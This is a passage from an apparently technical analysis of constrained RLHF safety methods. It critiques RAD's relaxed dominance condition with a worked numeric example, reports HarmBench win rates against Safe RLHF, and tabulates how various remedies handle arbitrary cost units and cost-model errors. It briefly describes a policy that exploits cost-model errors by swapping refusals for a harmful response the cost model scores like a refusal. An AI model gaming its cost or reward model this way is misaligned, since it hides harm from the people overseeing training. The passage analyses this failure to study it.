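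RAD also trains on a looser condition than true dominance. It takes the cost gap between the two models at each quantile, counts only the gaps where the policy has the lower cost, and requires their average to be at least κ, which the experiments set to 10. Doubling the costs doubles this average, so a κ of 10 becomes easier to meet. If the costs were probabilities, no policy could meet it. κ therefore brings back the dependence on an arbitrary cost unit, and λ is the price of one unit of this average gap.

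Because only improvements count, a policy can meet the condition while its worst responses become more harmful. Suppose four equal groups of responses have costs of −2, 0, 2 and 4 under the reference model and −30, −20, −5 and 10 under the new policy. The counted gaps are 28, 20, 7 and 0, which average 13.75. The policy passes easily, although the cost of its worst group rises from 4 to 10. The paper guarantees lower risk only if such reversals vanish, and it reports that they typically approach zero by the end of training.

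RAD can give more weight to the worst quantiles, which should reduce the chance of such reversals. GPT-4o-mini compared RAD's responses with Safe RLHF's on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. A version of RAD that emphasized high costs won 28.0% of comparisons and lost 19.9%, with the rest tied. The unweighted version won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. The results varied by several percentage points between training runs, so the evidence only modestly favors some weightings.

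Neither version solves the problem of exploited errors. If the cost model assigns D the same cost as a refusal, replacing refusals with D leaves the cost distribution unchanged. Emphasizing the highest costs doesn't help either, because D never appears among them.

### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Arbitrary unit | Cost-model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of an unsafe label | Fixed for cost if calibrated, but without severity | Not fixed |
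| Division by the spread | Partly fixed; drifts unless the spread comes from a fixed set | Not fixed |
| Rating anchors | Fixed if the rating scale has meaningful intervals | Not fixed for harms that raters miss |
| Prices for named pairs | Fixed for those pairs | Not fixed, but sometimes visible |
| Strength of preference or direct trade-offs | Fixed, with help and harm on one scale | Can correct spacing, but not unrecognized harm |
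| CAN and LARA | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Fixed penalty | Not fixed | Not fixed |
| Pessimistic scores and ensembles | Not fixed | Reduced where data are missing |
| Fresh labels | Give a readable harm rate, but no unit for λ | Reduced for harms that annotators recognize |
| Independent judge for λ | Fixed for the limit, but not for λ | Can correct the limit, but not the scores of individual responses |
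| HC-RLHF | Not fixed | Covers sampling error only |
| RAD | Not fixed in the version used for training | Not fixed |
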